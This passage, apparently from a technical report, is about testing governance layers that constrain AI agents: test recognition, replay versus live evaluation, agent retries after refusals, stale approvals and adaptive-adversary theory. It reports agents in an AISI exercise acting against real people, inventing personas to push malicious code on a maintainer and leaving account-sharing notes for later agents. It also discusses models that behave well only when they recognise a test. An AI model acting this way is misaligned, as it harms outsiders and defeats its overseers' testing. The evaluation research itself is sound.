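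The correct answers in *DEMM-Bench* come from a rule file instead of human judges. Two mechanical passes over the rules agreed perfectly, which shows that the rules give repeatable answers but not that an auditor would accept them. Solozobov writes that the benchmark should change if a later human audit systematically disagrees with it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' layer scored lower on the human-judged legal cases, which suggests that independent judges can make a real difference, although those cases were also of a different kind.

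For the office assistant, the effects of shared authorship would probably appear in the approvals. If the engineer who wrote the payment gate pictured an approval as an email saying "approved", the engineer's test stream would be full of such emails. A real manager might reply "fine, but pay half now", and the gate would have no rule for the other half and the stream no test of it. Having someone else write the approvals would help more than having the same engineer write another 10,000 events.

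### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It resembles the DARPA problem, except that the governed model, rather than the detector, picks up on the regularities. An inbox with no newsletters, or a salary file conveniently next to a request from an outsider, might be enough for the model to recognize a test.

The operator's own test avoids this problem only because its proposals were scripted, so there was no model to recognise anything. To learn much about property C or the assistant's performance over time, the operator has to replace the script with a live model, and the problem then arises.

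Recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. Suppose a model recognises a share q of test runs as tests. It breaks a rule at rate v₁ in the runs it recognises and at rate v₀ in the others. The tester then observes

$$v_{\text{test}} = q\,v_1 + (1-q)\,v_0$$

If a model breaks a rule equally often whether or not it recognises that it is being tested, recognition doesn't distort the measured violation rate, however common it is. But suppose the model recognises 80% of test runs as tests, never breaks the rule in those, and breaks it in 5% of the rest. The tester would measure a violation rate of 1%, while the rate in live use, where there is no test to recognise, would be 5%.

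Showing that a model recognises a test takes different evidence from showing that recognition changes its behaviour. A model that writes "this looks like a test" in its working has given evidence of recognition, but it might have behaved the same way anyway. A model may also pick up the cue without writing anything about it. To measure the effect on behaviour, a tester has to hold the task fixed, vary only the cues that suggest a test, and compare how often the model breaks the rule. Comparing a test with live operation can't isolate this effect, because the two differ in too many other ways.

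Whether a model recognises an input as synthetic matters most when a test depends on the model taking an invented setting seriously. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether advanced models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The work was done at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models. A model that recognised the setting as invented might leave the research alone for that reason, and its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real laboratory. A model might also treat a setting it believed to be fictional as permission to do things it would otherwise avoid.

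### 122 runs with real internet access

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a case where this second possibility is an open question. In 122 runs, agents built on seven different models tried to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents attacked a simulated network but also had access to the real internet, partly so that they could download tools. AISI had switched off the model developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

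In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They therefore occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

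A closed simulation would have missed nearly all of this. The maintainer was not part of the simulated network, so an agent confined to that network could at most have made failed attempts to connect to the outside, which a tester might easily have attributed to a search for tools. AISI could in principle have simulated the code-sharing site and its maintainers, but only if someone had thought to do so, and AISI says it did not anticipate agents using the internet to act against real people.

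Runs also affected each other through the real site. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A simulation reset before every run would have prevented this. Because the runs were not independent, 9 out of 43 is a weak estimate of the underlying rate.

The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

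AISI also does not know what the agents took to be real. Its analysis so far is mixed on when they understood that they were acting in the real world and how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. The incident is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but poor evidence of whether they recognised that the situation was real. If an agent did take the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its conduct may be weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary work. But the maintainer would have been no better off, and a governance layer has to stop the action whatever the agent believed.

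### What invented streams do better

Testing on real inputs put strangers at risk in this case, and AISI has responded by tightening its controls on internet access. That is a safety argument for synthetic streams, but there are also arguments about evidence.

With real data, nobody has a complete list of the right answers. Mahoney and Chan presumed that the university traffic they mixed in was free of attacks, but when they checked it by hand, they found 33 suspicious web requests, including probes for a known weakness in Microsoft's web server. A detector that flagged one of these would have been right but scored as a false alarm. In *DEMM-Bench*, a log records what the program removed from each case, so every error can be counted. Solozobov points out that real incidents rarely come with such a record.

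Synthetic streams can also include dangers that a real log of any reasonable length would lack. Suppose one email in 20,000 contains a certain kind of fraud and the firm gets 200 emails a day. By the rule of three, the operator would have to record about 300 days of mail to have a 95% chance of getting at least one example. Invented examples would help show whether the layer stops the fraud, though not how often it arrives. For a rare and expensive fraud, the first question is usually more urgent.

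Both kinds of data can contribute to a single estimate. If the operator sorts attacks into kinds, the screen's live miss rate is

$$m = \sum_k w_k\, m_k$$

where m_k is the share of attacks of kind k that the screen misses, which synthetic messages can measure, and w_k is the share of live attacks that are of that kind, which has to come from real mail. Suppose the screen misses 0.2% of crude fake invoices and 8% of fraudulent replies sent from a supplier's stolen account. If the replies make up 10% of live attacks, the overall miss rate is 0.98% and property B just about holds. If they make up 20%, the rate is 1.76% and it does not. The screen and the synthetic messages are the same in both cases, so no amount of further synthetic testing could tell the operator which one it is in.

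The calculation also assumes that the invented messages of each kind resemble the real ones, so the problem of artefacts returns on a smaller scale. And it leaves out any kind of attack that is not on the operator's list. AISI's list, for example, did not include the pressure on a real maintainer.

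## Replayed logs and systems that respond

Suppose the operator has launched the assistant, recorded a month of real mail and payments, and now replays the recording through a new version of the governance layer. The recording has none of the problems of invented data, but its events all happened under the old version.

In the recording, a supplier bills the firm for £1,400 and the manager replies "fine". The old version accepts that as an approval and releases the payment. The bank confirms it, and a week later the supplier refunds £200 for a damaged item. The new version requires an approval to state the amount, so it blocks the payment during the replay, but it still receives the bank's confirmation. If it counts the confirmed payment, its running total of money spent is £1,400 too high. If it raises an alarm about an unauthorised payment, the alarm is false and the replay caused it. It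 then receives the refund for an invoice it never paid.

Replay also leaves out everything the block would have caused. The assistant might have asked the manager for a clearer approval or tried another payment tool, and the supplier would eventually have sent a reminder. The test can't show whether the new version handles any of this.

A replay is exact up to the first decision on which the new version differs from the old one. If the new version blocks a payment that the old one allowed, later events unrelated to that payment, such as another supplier's bill, are still usable, but the recorded consequences of the payment no longer apply. If the two versions never differ, the whole replay is valid, but the operator learns little about what the changes would do.

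### What agents do after a refusal

How much this matters depends on how agents respond when their calls are blocked. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a rule-checking layer between five language models and the tools of a simulated customer-service desk. In one condition, a blocked agent was told only that its call had not gone through. In the other, it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. Under the same rules, the layer blocked 983 calls without explanations and 719 with them. In one count, agents made about 1.9 blocked calls per distinct action without explanations (271 calls for 141 actions), compared with 1.4 with them.

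Both conditions apply identical rules and only the agent reads the explanation, so replaying a fixed log through them would have shown no difference. Some of the measured difference may be chance, since each task ran once per condition and two runs of the same task could diverge before any refusal.

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) counted how many further consequential actions a model proposed after its first refusal. Chen ran three models five times on each of two database tasks, and the averages for each model and task ranged from 1.0 to 2.4. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an operator cannot assume that a model's persistence on one task will hold on another. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that persist for much longer, repeating a blocked call or trying other blocked calls until they run out of budget. In one case, a layer refused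 50 calls in a row from the same agent.

Retries change what a miss rate means. Suppose a check misses a bad action 2% of the time, and the log holds one attempt. A live agent tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

A 2% rate in a replay and an 18% rate in a live test can both be correct, because the first is measured per attempt and the second per task.

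The attempts are probably not independent, though. A deterministic check gives the same answer to the same call in the same circumstances, so ten identical attempts leave the combined chance at 2%. If the agent uses two wordings five times each, the combined chance is about 4%. If each attempt alone has a 2% chance, the combined chance for ten can't exceed 20%, however the attempts are related.

The chance goes above 20% only if later attempts are better than earlier ones. Suppose each refusal raises the agent's chance on the next try by two percentage points, so that it starts at 2% and reaches 20% on the tenth. The agent then gets through about 69% of the time. It needs no bad intentions for this, because an explanation of why a call failed is also a clue to what would pass. (Opponents who exploit refusals on purpose are a separate problem.)

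Ten attempts is more than the averages Sankar and Chen measured. With two to three and a half attempts per task, the calculation that treats attempts as independent gives roughly 4% to 7%, which is still two to three times the rate in the log.

### Evidence from driving

The best measurements of the gap between replayed and responsive tests come from automated driving, where researchers score the same planning software both ways. NAVSIM, an open-loop test, gives a planner real recorded sensor data and scores the four seconds of driving it plans. The other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, puts the planner in a simulator for 220 short routes, carries out its plans step by step, and lets the other cars react.

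In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 planners and compared the rankings of the eight that had complete scores on both open-loop and closed-loop tests. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that an open-loop measure ranks the planners in the same order as the closed-loop driving score.

| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation with closed-loop score |
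|---|---|
| NAVSIM overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

An overall correlation of 0.90 supports open-loop testing, and only three of the 28 pairs of planners changed order. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, did much worse. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for it across seven planners, although the seven pairs of scores they print give about −0.14. A negative correlation is expected, because low error should go with a high driving score, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero with so few planners.

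Collision avoidance, the measure closest to what a governance layer reports, was the worst predictor in the table. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it, which left little difference to rank them by. Governance layers that all score around 99% on a frozen stream are hard to rank for the same reason.

The SafeDrive planner changed rank the most, from third in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop one. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it drove cautiously, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute its drop to penalties for slowness. They suggest that small deviations compound. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% on the open-loop progress measure, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and time out. They offer this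 as a candidate explanation, since correlations can't establish it.

The governance equivalent of SafeDrive would be a layer that blocks too much. Excessive caution appears to do little harm in a replay because nobody in the log has to wait, complain or work around the layer. In live use, a manager who receives forty approval requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

These numbers are limited evidence because they come from only eight planners, which differ in sensors and training as well as in planning method. The closed-loop score also varies by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, and the planners that swapped places were only 6 to 9 points apart, so chance may account for some of the swaps.

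*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives structural reasons to expect open-loop and closed-loop scores to disagree. An open-loop test scores a planner in situations that an expert driver reached, whereas in a closed-loop test the planner has to deal with the results of its own driving. Open-loop tests often penalize a safe path merely for differing from the recorded one, and other drivers in them typically don't react to the planner. Closed-loop scores also depend on the vehicle's controller, the simulator's physics and chance events, which may not appear in the logs. The survey therefore treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence, and warns that Bench2Drive scores remain tied to one simulator.

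Most of this applies to governance layers. A log of last month's payments contains only the situations the old layer let the assistant get into. A tester who scores a new layer against the old layer's decisions will count a reasonable hold as an error if the old layer let the payment through.

The analogy with driving is looser in other respects. Every turn of the wheel changes what a driver encounters next, whereas a layer that blocks one proposal in 200 leaves long stretches of the log intact. But when the layer does intervene, events depart from the log more abruptly. A car that brakes late is still on the same road, while an agent refused a payment may switch to a completely different tool. A correlation of 0.90 also concerns the order of the planners, not their absolute scores. It could help the operator choose between two screens, but not determine whether either misses under 1% of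 live attacks.

The closest evidence from software is *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each of its 324 fixed examples pairs a proposed action with the state of the screen, and the best guardrail correctly classified 79.9% of them as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The same guardrail then supervised a live agent on 45 tasks. The agent finished 17 tasks (37.8%) unsafely without the guardrail and 15 (33.3%) with it. The share of tasks finished safely didn't change.

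That result is disappointing for a guardrail with 80% accuracy, but the agent's reactions may not be the main cause. The guardrail also did much worse on fixed examples drawn from tasks like the live ones, so the live tasks were probably harder than the average example. To isolate the effect of the agent's reactions, a tester would have to score the guardrail on the same actions the live agent proposed, first as a fixed list and then with the agent free to respond.

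### What replay can still measure

Replay remains a good way to compare rules on identical proposals. Chen's system assigns risk units to each consequential action and deducts them from a budget. If too few units remain, the system substitutes something safer, such as a log entry describing the action. Chen recorded 360 runs without the system in place, 30 for each combination of three models and four database scenarios. He then replayed the same proposals under a range of budgets. No run carried out a destructive action, such as deleting a table, at budgets up to 6,250 units, but 53% did at 6,500. Since the proposals were identical, the jump must come from the budget.

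This reasoning works only if the layer itself is deterministic, and Chen sets out six conditions for that:

- The parser resolves ambiguous proposals by a fixed order and never asks the model what it meant.
- The rules may count steps but may not read the system clock.
- Any simulation used for pricing takes its random seed from the action, the state and the versions of the estimator and the contract.
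- Security tokens may contain random parts, but no decision depends on them.
- If a proposal is unreadable, the list of possible readings comes out in the same order every time.
- A fixed rule decides when to send an agent to a decoy tool.

The state also needs a standard written form, so that two databases with the same rows in a different order are written identically. Chen had tests for individual components but had not yet built the test that compares whole replays byte for byte.

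Even a perfectly deterministic replay provides little evidence about what happens after a refusal. No layer restrained Chen's agents during recording, so every proposal that follows a replayed refusal comes from an agent that had in fact carried out the refused action. Chen found a related limit with public logs from retail and airline agents. A version of the layer that passed refused actions to a human scored the same on losses as one that didn't, because the logs contained no human to respond.

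In Chen's live runs, as in replay, the layer prevented all the losses at a low budget, because at that budget it releases nothing that could cause them. The human workload could not have been measured from the recorded proposals. In the live runs, on the task that encouraged models to delete a table, the version with escalation sent a person an average of 1.8 to 3.0 requests per run, depending on the model.

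A log supports stronger conclusions if the decisions in it were partly random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) evaluates algorithms that choose which article to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page. A log records whether the visitor clicked the article on display, but not whether they would have clicked another. The researchers therefore used a log in which the site had picked each article uniformly at random from the candidates.

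A tester steps through the log and asks the new algorithm for its choice at each visit. If it matches the logged choice, the tester keeps the event and adds it to the algorithm's history. If not, the tester discards the event and the algorithm carries on as though the visit had never happened. Each event survives with probability 1/K, whatever the algorithm does, so the surviving events are a fair sample of live ones. Li and colleagues prove that

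$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{replay}}(h_T) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{live}}(h_T)$$

for every history h of T retained events. The price is data, because T usable events take KT logged ones on average. The method also extends to logs with unequal random choices, at a further cost in data.

The proof assumes that each visit is an independent draw from the same distribution, so one visitor's click can't depend on what an earlier visitor saw. The method therefore supplies the missing response to a single decision, but it still assumes that earlier decisions don't affect later inputs.

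The office assistant's operator could use this for small decisions. For example, it could release or hold payments under £20 at random, with equal probability, and later use the log to estimate how a new rule for those payments would have worked. It could not do this for property A, because no firm will release unapproved £5,000 payments at random. If the old layer always blocked them, the log contains no record of what follows a release.

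Treating a whole task as one event would let the method account for reactions within that task, but the amount of data needed grows very fast with the number of decisions. If a task involves ten random decisions with two options each, the new layer matches all ten logged decisions in about one of every 1,024 tasks. The operator would need about 307,000 logged tasks to keep 300 that match.

Replay has a subtler problem when conditions change, which *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls "time acceleration". News articles stay current for between a few hours and two days, and their click rates fall as they age. With ten candidates, the tester discards nine visits in ten, so an algorithm that learns as it goes has only a tenth of the visitors to learn from before the news is stale. An assistant that learns a supplier's habits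 from a thinned-out log would have the same problem. The bias may be small in some settings, since Li and colleagues found good agreement between their replays and live tests at Yahoo.

### Approvals that expire before use

Frozen tests also usually pause while a check runs. The next event doesn't arrive until the governance layer has responded, so the environment is the same after a two-hour check as after a two-second one.

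*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies approvals that become wrong before they are used. In its setting, software keeps adjusting a running system, and a checker must approve each adjustment before it takes effect. The system changes while the checker is working, even with no attacker involved.

One study used five simulators to compare the correct verdict on each proposed action at the time of the check with the correct verdict eight simulator steps later. Eight steps correspond to a two-second check if the software acts every quarter of a second. The correct verdict changed for 5.3% of proposals in the steadiest simulator and 48.4% in the least steady. These figures include changes in both directions, and a refusal that becomes outdated is only a missed opportunity. The share of initially correct approvals that had become wrong by the time of use is more worrying.

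| Simulated system | Approvals that expired, no safeguard | With the freshness gate |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Edge and cloud resource management | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Self-repairing online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection under changing load | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

Each figure rests on 30 pairs of runs with matched random seeds, or 60 pairs for job dispatch. The freshness gate estimates how many steps an approval will stay valid:

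$$\delta = \min\left(\delta_{\max},\; \frac{\max(m, 0)}{\max(v, \varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here m is the distance between the current state and the safety limit, v is the average size of recent changes per step, δ_max is a cap, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a sensor network may lose at most 10% of its packets, is losing 6%, and its loss rate has been changing by one percentage point per step. The approval is then valid for four steps. If the action takes effect after eight, the gate rejects it and uses a fallback. Because the estimate uses the average size of recent changes rather than the largest possible change, a sudden jump can still invalidate an approval that the gate lets through.

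Shraga and colleagues also checked whether the gate was rejecting too much, but only in the sensor network, one of their five simulators. The system's performance score was −960 both with and without the gate. A fixed deadline for all approvals lowered it to −1,200.

The approvals in the table came from a reference program that was correct by definition at the time of the check. When four language models acted as the checker in the sensor network, between 11.5% and 36.8% of their approvals were wrong by the time they were used. Some of those were probably wrong from the start. Shraga and colleagues did not run the language models and the gate together, so their combined performance is unknown.

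Their measurements are also a kind of replay. They held each action fixed and judged it against later recorded states. This method can detect that an approval went stale, but they acknowledge that it doesn't reconstruct what would have happened if the system had delayed or rejected the action.

The percentages are specific to fast-changing systems and don't apply to invoices. A supplier's bank details rarely change in an afternoon, but a manager may take two days to approve a payment, and the supplier can send a corrected bill in that time. Rechecking the approval at payment handles most such cases, provided the gate reads current records.

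The operator can also restore some of the missing timing to a frozen test. If the log includes timestamps, the test program can keep delivering events while the layer decides, which will reveal stale approvals. The test still won't show what the assistant does while it waits, such as proposing the same payment again because the first one seems stuck.

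## Fixed and adaptively chosen inputs: what the theory proves

An attacker who rewords a blocked email uses each refusal to learn what the screen lets through, whereas an agent that retries a blocked payment is only trying to finish its task. The transfer argument assumes that nobody chooses inputs as the attacker does. For some kinds of software, mathematicians have proved how much depends on that assumption.

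An oblivious adversary writes the entire stream before seeing any output. The stream can be as difficult as the adversary likes, but it can't depend on random numbers that the system has yet to draw. An adaptive adversary chooses one item at a time. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a game played in rounds. In each round, the adversary picks an item, the algorithm processes it and publishes an answer, and the adversary sees the answer before picking the next item. The adversary wins if any answer is wrong.

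Let r be the algorithm's random numbers and δ the failure probability it may have. The two guarantees are then

$$\text{oblivious:}\quad \forall \sigma:\;\; \Pr\nolimits_r[\,A_r \text{ is right throughout } \sigma\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

$$\text{adaptive:}\quad \forall S:\;\; \Pr\nolimits_r[\,A_r \text{ is right throughout } S(A_r)\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

where σ is a fixed stream, S is a strategy for choosing items, and S(A_r) is the stream that results when the strategy plays against the algorithm. In the second line the stream can depend on r, because the outputs do. A frozen test is weaker evidence than either guarantee, since it tries a single σ.

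### A cut-off on a line

Suppose, as a simplification, that every email has a score between 0 and 1, and all emails at or above some unknown cut-off are malicious. A learner predicts whether each new email is malicious and then finds out the truth.

If the emails arrive at random, a simple learner does well. It calls an email malicious only if an earlier malicious email had the same score or a lower one. It can then go wrong only on a malicious email that scores below all the malicious ones before it. Among n + 1 random emails, at most one is the lowest-scoring malicious email, and it is no more likely to have arrived last than in any other position. The chance of a mistake on the newest email is therefore at most

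$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

or about 0.33% after 300 emails.

An adversary can instead always send an email whose score lies in the undecided region, between the highest score known to be harmless and the lowest known to be malicious. Both labels are still possible there, so the adversary can make any prediction wrong. Each answer shrinks the region, but on a continuous line it always contains another score, so the learner makes a mistake in every round. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) arranges the adversary's questions as an infinite tree, with the midpoint of the line at the root, the two quarter points below it, and so on.

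The adversary can decide the correct answers as it goes without breaking the rules, because those answers always fit some cut-off. Against a deterministic learner, it could have worked out the whole exchange beforehand and fixed the cut-off at the start.

If the scores are rounded to about six decimal places, leaving only 2^20 possible cut-offs (a little over a million), a learner can guarantee at most 20 mistakes, where before the number was unlimited. A halving learner does this by keeping a list of the cut-offs that fit everything so far and predicting what most of them imply. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so after 20 mistakes only one cut-off is left. No learner can guarantee fewer. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit Maass and Turán with proving that the best possible guarantee for n cut-offs is exactly log₂ n,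 rounded down.

Two standard measures capture the difference. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off can make the lower of two scores malicious and the higher one harmless. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best deterministic learner. For cut-offs it is infinite on the continuous line and 20 on the grid. For any set of rules H,

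$$\mathrm{VC}(H) \;\le\; \mathrm{Ldim}(H) \;\le\; \log_2 |H|$$

as *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) records. On random examples, the achievable error rate falls roughly as the VC dimension divided by n, so a learner can have an excellent record on random mail and no guarantee at all against chosen mail.

Daga and Ramu extend the exact count from a cut-off to a band, where a rule flags scores between two limits. On 2^20 points their formula gives 38 mistakes. The obvious learner waits for a first score inside the band and then runs a binary search for each end. For about half of the grid sizes below 100,000, an adversary can force this learner into one more mistake than necessary. Daga and Ramu construct a learner that is optimal in the worst case but makes more mistakes on average than the obvious one on random streams. An operator who compared the two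 on a frozen random stream would therefore choose the one with the weaker guarantee. One extra mistake matters little here, but ranking screens by their scores on ordinary traffic can mislead in the same way.

Most of the learner's mistakes in the cut-off example come from the inputs being hostile rather than adaptive. Suppose the adversary picks one of the 2^20 cut-offs by flipping a coin 20 times, and writes down in advance the 20 midpoint questions that lead to it. Any learner will get about half of them wrong, because each answer is a fresh coin flip. So a frozen stream can be hard if it is designed to be. Seeing the learner's predictions lets the adversary at most double the number of mistakes here, but it helps far more in the next examples.

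### Outputs that give away random choices

Suppose the governance layer keeps a random sample of invoices for an auditor, and an attacker can tell which ones it sampled, perhaps because the auditor writes to the sender. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes an attack that fits this case. The attacker starts with a range of £0 to £1,000 and sends an invoice for the midpoint, £500. If the layer samples it, the next invoice is for £750. If not, the next is for £250. The attacker keeps sending the midpoint of the remaining range, so every later invoice is larger than any the layer has already sampled and smaller than any it has passed over. The auditor ends up with exactly the smallest invoices in the stream, although the layer chose each one at random.

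If amounts are in whole pence, the attacker can halve the range only about 17 times, for the same reason that the grid limited the learner's mistakes. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that this connection is general. A large enough random sample stays representative against an adaptive adversary exactly when the questions people ask of it, such as "what share of invoices is below £x?", form a class with finite Littlestone dimension. The survey *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) adds that the required sample size follows the usual bound, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. Sampling therefore often still works against an adaptive adversary, but it requires a larger sample.

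Compressed summaries are more fragile. Suppose a large company's layer watches requests from millions of accounts and needs to know whether a few accounts have most of the open requests. If account i has x_i open requests, the sum of squares

$$F_2 = \sum_i x_i^2$$

is large when requests are concentrated. Counting every account separately takes too much memory, so the layer uses the AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy. It gives each account a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, and stores only the signed total Z. Because the signs are independent, the cross-terms cancel on average:

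$$Z = \sum_i s_i x_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2] = \sum_i x_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{E}[s_i s_j]\,x_i x_j = F_2$$

The cancellation requires the requests to be independent of the signs. An attacker who controls many accounts and sees the estimate, but not the signs, can break that condition. The attacker opens one request from each account in turn, leaving it open if the estimate rises and cancelling it if the estimate falls. All the accounts with open requests then have the same sign. With 1,000 such accounts, the true F₂ is 1,000, but Z is 1,000 or −1,000, so the estimate is a million.

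In practice the layer would average many such totals, but Woodruff and Zhou outline a similar attack on the averaged version. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that the AMS sketch also fails when the attacker can add requests but not cancel them.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, prove a much more general result about linear sketches, which are summaries made of weighted totals of the counts. No linear sketch can keep estimating the square root of F₂ to within any fixed factor against an adaptive adversary, even if it stores nearly as many totals as there are accounts. The adversary gradually learns which combinations of totals the sketch uses, and can then find activity that changes the sketch too little to be distinguished from no activity.

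The number of queries in such attacks grows polynomially with the size of the sketch, but can still be very large. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ0 Estimation for Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on sketches that estimate how many accounts are active. Against a sketch with r totals, the attack takes about r⁸ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 totals that is 10¹⁶ queries, far more than anyone could send, though a better attack may need fewer.

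Inputs can come to depend on a sketch's earlier outputs without anyone intending harm. Hardt and Woodruff mention a grocery store that uses a sketch to find its best sellers and then restocks accordingly, which changes later sales. The usual guarantee no longer applies to the store's data, although accidental dependence will rarely do as much harm as an attack.

### What robustness costs

A deterministic algorithm avoids the problem if it is correct on every possible stream, because whatever the attacker sends is one of those streams. The payment gate in property A is one such algorithm, provided its code compares payee, account and amount correctly. Determinism alone isn't enough, since a deterministic screen that misses one phrasing will miss it every time.

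A deterministic guarantee can require a lot of memory. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues point out that a deterministic method for estimating the number of distinct items in a stream needs memory proportional to the number of possible items, while a randomised method needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of that number. A small firm can count everything exactly and should probably do so. A company with hundreds of millions of accounts may have to make a randomised method robust instead.

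The crudest way is to run a separate copy of the algorithm, with its own random numbers, for every answer it will ever give. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues reduce the number of copies by publishing only rounded answers. Their method, sketch switching, repeats the same rounded answer until the active copy's estimate has changed enough to require a new one. It then publishes the new answer, retires that copy and moves on to the next. The adversary learns about a copy's random numbers only when that copy is about to retire. The number of copies depends on the flip number λ, which is how often the true value can change by the chosen factor. A count that only grows, from one to a million, can rise by 10% about

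$$\lambda \approx \frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 1.1} \approx 145$$

times, so 145 copies replace a million.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) uses differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. It adds noise to an answer so that the answer reveals very little about any one record. Here the records are the random numbers each copy uses. All the copies process the stream, and the algorithm publishes a noisy median of their answers, updating it only when enough copies disagree with the last published value. Memory use grows with √λ instead of λ. For a flip number of 145, the method's extra logarithmic factors could easily cancel this reduction, but the method saves memory when the true value changes often.

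Some problems have no cheap fix. Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, prove that for every w there is a streaming problem that takes memory of order

$$\log^2 w \;\text{ against an oblivious adversary, but at least }\; w \;\text{ against an adaptive one.}$$

If w is about a million and we ignore constants, that is 400 units of memory compared with a million. In their problem, the stream starts with a set of data points, followed by yes/no questions. The algorithm must estimate the share of data points for which the answer is yes. If the questions were fixed in advance, a small random sample of the points would be enough. An adaptive questioner can use the answers to work out which points are in the sample, then ask about a feature that those points share and most others lack. Kaplan and colleagues add cryptographic machinery to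 make the result hold however much computing power the algorithm has, which makes the problem rather artificial. Their result also shows that a memory overhead of about √λ is generally unavoidable.

For more natural problems the gap can disappear. Researchers widely believed that estimating F₂ robustly, in streams where items can also be removed, would take memory proportional to the number of possible items. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refuted this with an algorithm that draws fresh random numbers partway through the stream and whose memory grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) reduces the memory to that of an algorithm for fixed streams, up to logarithmic factors. Hardt and Woodruff's theorem still holds, because the new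 algorithms are not linear sketches. A proof that one kind of defence must fail against adaptive inputs therefore does not rule out other kinds.

### Testers who adapt to their own test

In the problem Kaplan and colleagues study, the questioner learns which points are in the sample. An engineer who tunes a screen on the same frozen stream is in much the same position.

Suppose an early version of the operator's screen misses 2% of malicious messages of the kind the tester writes, including six of the 300 test messages. The engineer reads those six, adds a rule for each, and reruns the test, and the screen now catches all 300. If the new rules catch only near copies of those six messages, the true miss rate is still about 2%, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%. The bound is wrong even though nobody cheated, because the rule of three applies only to a screen finished before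 anyone looked at the test messages, and the engineer used those messages to revise this one.

Overfitting, meaning a fit to the accidents of particular data, can happen even if the engineer sees only scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound the damage by counting what the scores could have revealed. If a statistical check fails with probability β for any design chosen in advance, and the engineer has seen k bits of earlier results, the check fails with probability at most

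$$2^k \beta$$

because there are at most 2^k histories the engineer could have reacted to.

The same counting argument works for the screen. Suppose the test program reports only "pass" or "fail", nothing else about the messages reaches the engineer, and the tenth version is the first to pass. Only one history leads there, nine failures in a row, so the ten versions might as well have been fixed in advance. The 95% bound on the miss rate then comes from

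$$10\,(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 1.75\%$$

compared with 1% for a single attempt. If the program reports the number of misses each time, there are about 300⁹ possible histories of nine failed runs, and the guaranteed bound rises to about 17%. That is a worst case, and a sensible engineer would probably do much better. But the less a test reveals, the longer it stays useful.

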